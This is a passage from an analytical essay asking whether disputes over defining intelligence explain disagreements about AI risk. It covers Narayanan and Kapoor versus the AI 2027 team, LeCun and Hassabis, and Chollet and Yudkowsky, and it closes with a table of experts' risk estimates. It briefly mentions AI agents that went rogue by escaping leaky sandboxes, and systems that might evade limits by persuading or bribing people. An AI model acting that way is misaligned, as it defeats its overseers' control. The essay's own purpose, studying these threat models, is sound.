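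However, some of this agreement comes from the definition. Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast on the difficulty of making AI reliable, adaptable and able to work without supervision. Strong AGI, by definition, has already overcome those difficulties. They can therefore accept that strong AGI would transform the world without becoming more worried that this will happen. Similarly, the doubter in the first section raised his conditional estimate when the definition became more demanding.

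The third point uses a lower standard than strong AGI: beating human experts on every capability benchmark that leading developers had used for their 2025 models. Both sides thought AI might do this by 2027 or 2028, but they disagreed about what would follow. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think the benchmarks measure the ability to do a job. The AI 2027 team accepts that there is a gap between scores and useful work, but thinks some of the benchmarks are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. The two sides disagree about when strong AGI will arrive, but nearly agree about what would follow from it.

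The remaining disagreement is large. In November 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, his colleague Thomas Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor give no date, but they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Since strong AGI would match people at virtually everything, this implies that it won't arrive before about 2075, 40 years after the latest of the three medians. Both sides accept the same definition, as did the people in the 2023 collaboration who differed by 405 years over when AI will displace humans.

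Part of the dispute over dates might still be verbal. Narayanan and Kapoor regard any form of AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. If they meant this as a rule about the word, no system in a laboratory could count as strong AGI, however capable it was. But the two sides also disagree about questions that don't depend on the term. Suppose a company finishes training a system and gives it a job it has never done. They can still disagree about whether the system could match a top human within weeks or whether developers would first need years of trial and error in real workplaces. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for feedback from real use to limit the pace. AI 2027 predicts that the biggest gains will come from automated research inside AI companies.

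The two teams agree that a world with strong AGI would not be normal, but that doesn't mean they agree it would be deadly. The statement gives no probability of catastrophe if strong AGI arrives, so it doesn't show whether they would still disagree about the risk, as the tournament's two groups did after assuming AGI. The sixth point suggests that they would, since the AI 2027 authors expect other controls to fail as AI becomes more superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor think such controls will help people manage AI.

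### Does talking about power avoid the question of intelligence?

Some critics think Narayanan and Kapoor reintroduce the idea they set out to avoid. The AI Futures Project notes that they end up discussing dangerously capable AI anyway. Narayanan foresees systems to which chief executives might defer on many decisions, and *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly objects that these systems look a lot like AGI.

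One participant in that discussion replied that executives could defer to many separate systems, each with fairly narrow skills. Another thought Narayanan expected general systems eventually, but later than most people do and only after long use in the real world. On that reading, the disagreement is about timelines.

The critics are right about one part of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that control is much more tractable *if* AI does not become meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance. That is a claim about relative cognitive ability, even though it doesn't use the word "intelligence". They also accept that in chess a human working with a computer can hardly do better than defer to it. If strategy or politics became like chess, a human–AI team would match the AI only because the human had stopped contributing. Comparing AI with assisted people would then hide the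 loss of control that AI 2027 warns about.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments doesn't depend on a ceiling for AI. They think many limits on an AI system's power, such as laws, access rights and the need for physical experiments, lie outside the system, and that it cannot remove them by improving its own design. The participants in the 2023 collaboration disagreed about whether a very capable system could get round such limits by persuading or bribing people. Replacing "intelligence" with "power" makes that question easier to see but doesn't answer it.

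*AI is not normal technology*, a critique from 2026, makes a different objection, that gradual early effects wouldn't show that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim was that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They had already said that they weren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, and they admitted that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title. This answers the objection that they misclassified AI, but they still need to explain why lessons from electricity would apply to a technology that might do its own research.

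### A difference of worldview

Another objection is that a list of eleven agreements hides how deeply the two sides differ. Narayanan and Kapoor had made much the same point two months before the joint statement. They described the two positions as worldviews, each with its own assumptions, vocabulary, ways of reading evidence and perhaps values. Combining them may produce an inconsistent mixture. A reader who commented on the statement in Asterisk wrote that AI 2027 treats progress as depending mainly on what AI can do, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it depends mainly on the world outside AI.

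In the statement, the two sides openly say that they "wildly" disagree about the long term, and they limit most of their shared predictions to this decade. As in the tournament and the 2023 collaboration, people with very different expectations for the century made similar forecasts for the next few years. The objection is a good reason not to treat the eleven agreements as a sign that the two sides have nearly converged.

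The difference in worldview also complicates the search for evidence. The AI 2027 authors often ask what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, and treat the lack of an answer as a weakness of the normal technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that detailed scenarios make sense only within the AI 2027 worldview, since the future depends on choices people have yet to make. They also say a breakthrough in capabilities shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly.

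Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote AI as Normal Technology, don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, but they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. Both sides therefore have reason to watch how much AI speeds up AI research, which is a better test of their disagreement than most benchmark scores.

According to a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, the AI 2027 team judged that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while the boost that AI gave to its own development was only 17% of what they had expected by then. They had already moved their median dates back by two to four years between April and November 2025. They attributed that shift to events and improvements to their model, and the definition of strong AGI can't explain it. But Lifland's later date of 2035 is still much closer to his original 2031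 than to anything Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also tried to measure the obstacles their argument relies on. In February 2026 they announced a paper that aims to quantify the gap between what AI agents can do and what they do reliably. They are also developing a test, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early-warning system for abilities that could transform parts of the economy. They consider such abilities necessary for large effects but not always sufficient. If AI agents became reliable and the economy still changed slowly, that would support their view that the main obstacles lie outside the technology.

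## Public disputes over the word intelligence

Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI 2027 team still disagreed after they had agreed on a definition. Other prominent researchers have argued about the definition itself, including whether general intelligence exists and whether a machine can be intelligent apart from its surroundings. If different ideas of intelligence produce different risk estimates, the effect should be easiest to see in these disputes.

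### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was leaving Meta to build his own company, said on The Information Bottleneck podcast (*EP20*, 2025) that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves. In a talk reported by Columbia Engineering, he said that there are problems people cannot imagine, which would explain why their intelligence seems general to them.

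Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it learns from. By "general" he meant that a system built like the brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. He found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

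Most of the argument between LeCun and Hassabis is about the words "general", "universal" and "intelligence". LeCun's point about chess concerns what people can do with the memory they have, and Hassabis's point about Turing machines concerns what a brain could learn without that limit, so both can be true. LeCun expects machines eventually to surpass people in every field where people are intelligent, but he objects to the term "AGI". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him calling it "kind of a misnomer" and proposing "Advanced Machine Intelligence" instead.

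LeCun and Hassabis might still disagree about how and when developers will reach human-level intelligence. LeCun called predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional" and said that language models would never get there. But even on these questions, Hassabis is closer to LeCun than their exchange suggests. Fortune (2026) reported in January that both men, speaking separately at Davos, had said that today's large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" AGI.

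The label causes similar confusion within DeepMind. Shane Legg, who co-founded the company and co-wrote one of the definitions in the first section, said in December 2025 that "minimal AGI" could arrive as early as 2028. He meant AI agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks, a lower standard than matching people at nearly all of them. Someone collecting AGI forecasts from DeepMind could easily conclude that its researchers disagree about how soon AI will reach a given level when they are using "AGI" for different levels.

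The Decoder suggests that LeCun's definition of intelligence shapes his view of the risk. He defines it as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan, and he argues that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. This follows from his definition, which doesn't include wants. But many people who fear AI agree with him on this point. The concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration thought an AI might kill people without hating them, because control of resources helps with almost any goal. To answer that argument, LeCun must also claim that developers can give AI systems goals and limits that prevent such harm.

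His claim that no intelligence is general doesn't support his argument either. If people are as specialised as he says, a specialised intelligence was enough to give humans power over all other species.

### LeCun's reasons for not worrying

On 1 October 2026, Forlini (2026) reported LeCun's latest view of the risk in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. His arguments that autumn were mostly about what AI can do and how engineers can control it. In Paris in September, he said that large language models are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) comments that he and Dario Amodei therefore disagree about the technology that is supposed to create the risk, as well as the risk itself.

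LeCun gave more reasons in Seoul on 12 October, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it only reproduces knowledge people already have. He expects AI to improve gradually in many fields, so he doesn't think a superhuman system could suddenly appear and take over. He thinks developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place.

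Chalmers's test would ban the word "smart", but the argument can be made without it. LeCun thinks these systems don't understand the physical world well enough. Amodei could accept that about today's AI and still worry about what comes next, so this reason can't justify a low estimate of AI risk for the whole century. LeCun is also trying to remove the limitation. In the talk that Language Log quoted, he called for systems that learn how the world works from sensory input, have memory, and plan actions to fulfil an objective.

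LeCun wants to build machines with many of the same abilities as APS systems, the planning agents in Carlsmith's argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, but he is not worried about extinction. The two seem to disagree more about whether people can control such machines than about what the machines would be like.

The same disagreement came up over incidents in which AI agents went rogue. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside them. A pessimist could agree that a sandbox leaked and still be alarmed that an agent got out. LeCun and the pessimist would then disagree about whether engineers can keep sandboxes secure as agents become more capable.

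LeCun also points out that robots still can't do what any cat can. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, rejects a single scale of intelligence, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, so failing at an obvious task, such as one any cat can do, doesn't by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. The paper also notes that predictions of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on a single scale. Rejecting the scale therefore weakens an argument for worrying about AI as well as an argument against worrying.

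### Chollet and Yudkowsky on an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement fast enough to leave people far behind. In November 2017 Chollet published an essay called "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", which argued that the idea came from misunderstanding both intelligence and the behaviour of self-improving systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. He answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

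Chollet argued that a mind's abilities depend on its body, surroundings and culture. A human brain placed in an octopus might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. In the AI Podcast interview *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he said the idea of an intelligence explosion relies on an implicit definition of intelligence.

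Yudkowsky replied that the theorem counts every possible world equally, including those with no patterns to learn. The real world has plenty. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives:

probability of heads on the next toss = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 50% before any tosses, and at 151 ÷ 227, or about 67%, after 150 heads and 75 tails. A program that always answers 73% does better than Laplace's rule on a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but very badly on one that lands heads 7% of the time. Laplace's rule soon does well on both. A person can also notice that a coin is alternating between heads and tails, while the rule's estimate stays near 50%. None of these methods works in every possible world, but some work on a much wider range of the problems people actually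 meet. Hassabis made much the same distinction in his reply to LeCun.

Yudkowsky agreed that any mind needs experience but said this didn't show that it needs a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying human games, surpassed the best human players after three days of playing itself. That example is less convincing for tasks a computer can't simulate, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue about self-driving cars. But how much real-world experience an AI will need is a factual question that can't be settled by defining intelligence.

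He also made an argument much like Chalmers's test. He observed that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and said that a similar gap between AI and humans would be worth worrying about. His answer to anyone who didn't want to call it an intelligence gap was "call it what you like".

Chollet's second argument was that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that self-improvement is real but says it typically doesn't cause an explosion, for this reason. In the essay he wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky called this "a startling assertion". He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster but who could do no new physics or biology experiments. He thought other parts of the work would hold them back, but that they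 might still make progress 50 times as fast.

A simple model shows what his figure implies. Suppose faster thinking cannot shorten a share s of research time, but makes the rest go 1,000 times faster. Then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ 1,000)

For a speed-up of 50, s, the share of time taken by experiments and other delays, has to be about 2%. If s were half, the speed-up would be only about 2. In this model, Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree about the size of s, and they could argue about it without mentioning intelligence. The model leaves out ways around a bottleneck. Yudkowsky expected the researchers to choose smaller experiments, for example.

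Chollet and Yudkowsky talked past each other about "progress". Chollet said that science advances at a steady rate, and that physics made about as much progress in 1950–2000 as in 1900–1950. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science but blamed human institutions, a problem he didn't expect a single AI to have. Chollet also claimed that no complex system in the real world grows exponentially, and Yudkowsky pointed to world GDP as proof that some do. GDP is a good answer to that claim, but it doesn't measure scientific discovery.

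Chollet's argument depends more on his concept of intelligence than LeCun's does in his dispute with Hassabis. If abilities depend on a mind's surroundings, the surroundings are an obvious place to look for bottlenecks. But the concept doesn't show how severe those bottlenecks are. Someone who thinks most human intelligence resides in civilisation could still expect AI to speed up all of civilisation, and someone who thinks it resides in individual brains could still expect a brilliant machine to spend years waiting for laboratory results.

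AI could still be dangerous even if Chollet is right about the explosion, because his conclusion is about speed and Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe doesn't require an explosion. Chollet did worry about companies using AI to manipulate people, and published an essay about it in March 2018.

### Do people with similar ideas give similar estimates?

If ideas about intelligence determined risk estimates, people who shared an idea would tend to share an estimate. The table compares eight well-known people.

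| Person | Idea of intelligence | Statement about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Predicting consequences and planning; never general | "Zero concerns" about extinction (October 2026) |
| François Chollet | Learning new skills efficiently; depends on surroundings | An intelligence explosion is implausible (2017); manipulation is a worry (2018) |
| Demis Hassabis | Extremely general in humans; able in theory to learn anything computable | Signed a statement on extinction risk (May 2023) |
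| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Solving a broad range of real-world problems | Above 95% (undated) |
| Joseph Carlsmith | Loosely, abilities such as planning, learning and communicating | Above 10% by 2070 (May 2022) |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Not defined with the estimate | 10% to 20% (reported September 2026); above 50% (undated) |
| Yoshua Bengio | Not defined with the statement | Signed the same statement (May 2023); even 1% is unacceptable (undated) |
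| Paul Christiano | Not defined with the statement | "Meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control (September 2026); 50% (undated) |

Hassabis, Hinton and Bengio signed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the statement gives no probability. Amadori and colleagues took the undated figures for Yudkowsky and Christiano from Wikipedia. Hinton's higher figure comes from *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Wiblin, a podcast host, quotes Bengio's remark about 1%.

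Some of these people do fit the explanation that different definitions lead to different risk estimates. LeCun and Chollet both deny that intelligence is general, and neither expects AI to suddenly escape human control. LeCun has since moved even closer to Chollet's view, saying in a later article in The Decoder that people show real intelligence when they solve new problems without prior training. Hassabis, who defends general intelligence, takes the risk of extinction more seriously than LeCun does.

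But Hassabis and Yudkowsky have very similar ideas of intelligence. Both think humans are general in the sense that matters and accept that no system can be good at everything. Yudkowsky puts the risk above 95% and has called for shutting down AI development, while Hassabis leads the development of Google's Gemini models. Hassabis presumably doesn't think AI is almost certain to kill everyone, though his signature isn't an estimate and people sometimes build things they consider dangerous. LeCun and Carlsmith, as described above, also focus on similar abilities but reach very different conclusions.

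People can also disagree about the concept of intelligence and still have similar estimates of AI risk. Garfinkel finds the idea of superintelligence coherent and LeCun rejects the idea of general intelligence, but both consider a catastrophe very unlikely.

Hinton's two figures differ by a factor of at least 2.5. The book's website calls the higher one his "independent personal assessment", so the lower one may partly take other experts' opinions into account. If so, how much someone trusts people who disagree with them can change their estimate considerably, even if their definition of intelligence stays the same.

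Eight famous people are too few to measure how often a particular concept of intelligence accompanies a particular estimate of risk, and journalists may quote some of them because their views are extreme. Their statements also concern different outcomes. Christiano, for example, has given separate probabilities for an AI takeover and for most people dying. Bengio's remark about 1% is about the risk he would accept, not the risk he expects. The comparison can show that people with similar ideas of intelligence sometimes disagree greatly about risk, but not that this is typical.

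Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn about superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses the danger. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls such a split a sign of an immature field, and compares it to physicists arguing about basic principles while setting off ever larger explosions. The field may well be immature, but the three could still disagree because they define intelligence differently, since immature fields often lack agreed terms. Immaturity also doesn't explain why LeCun is the one who isn't worried. His own explanation is that language models are limited, progress will be gradual and engineers can make AI safe.
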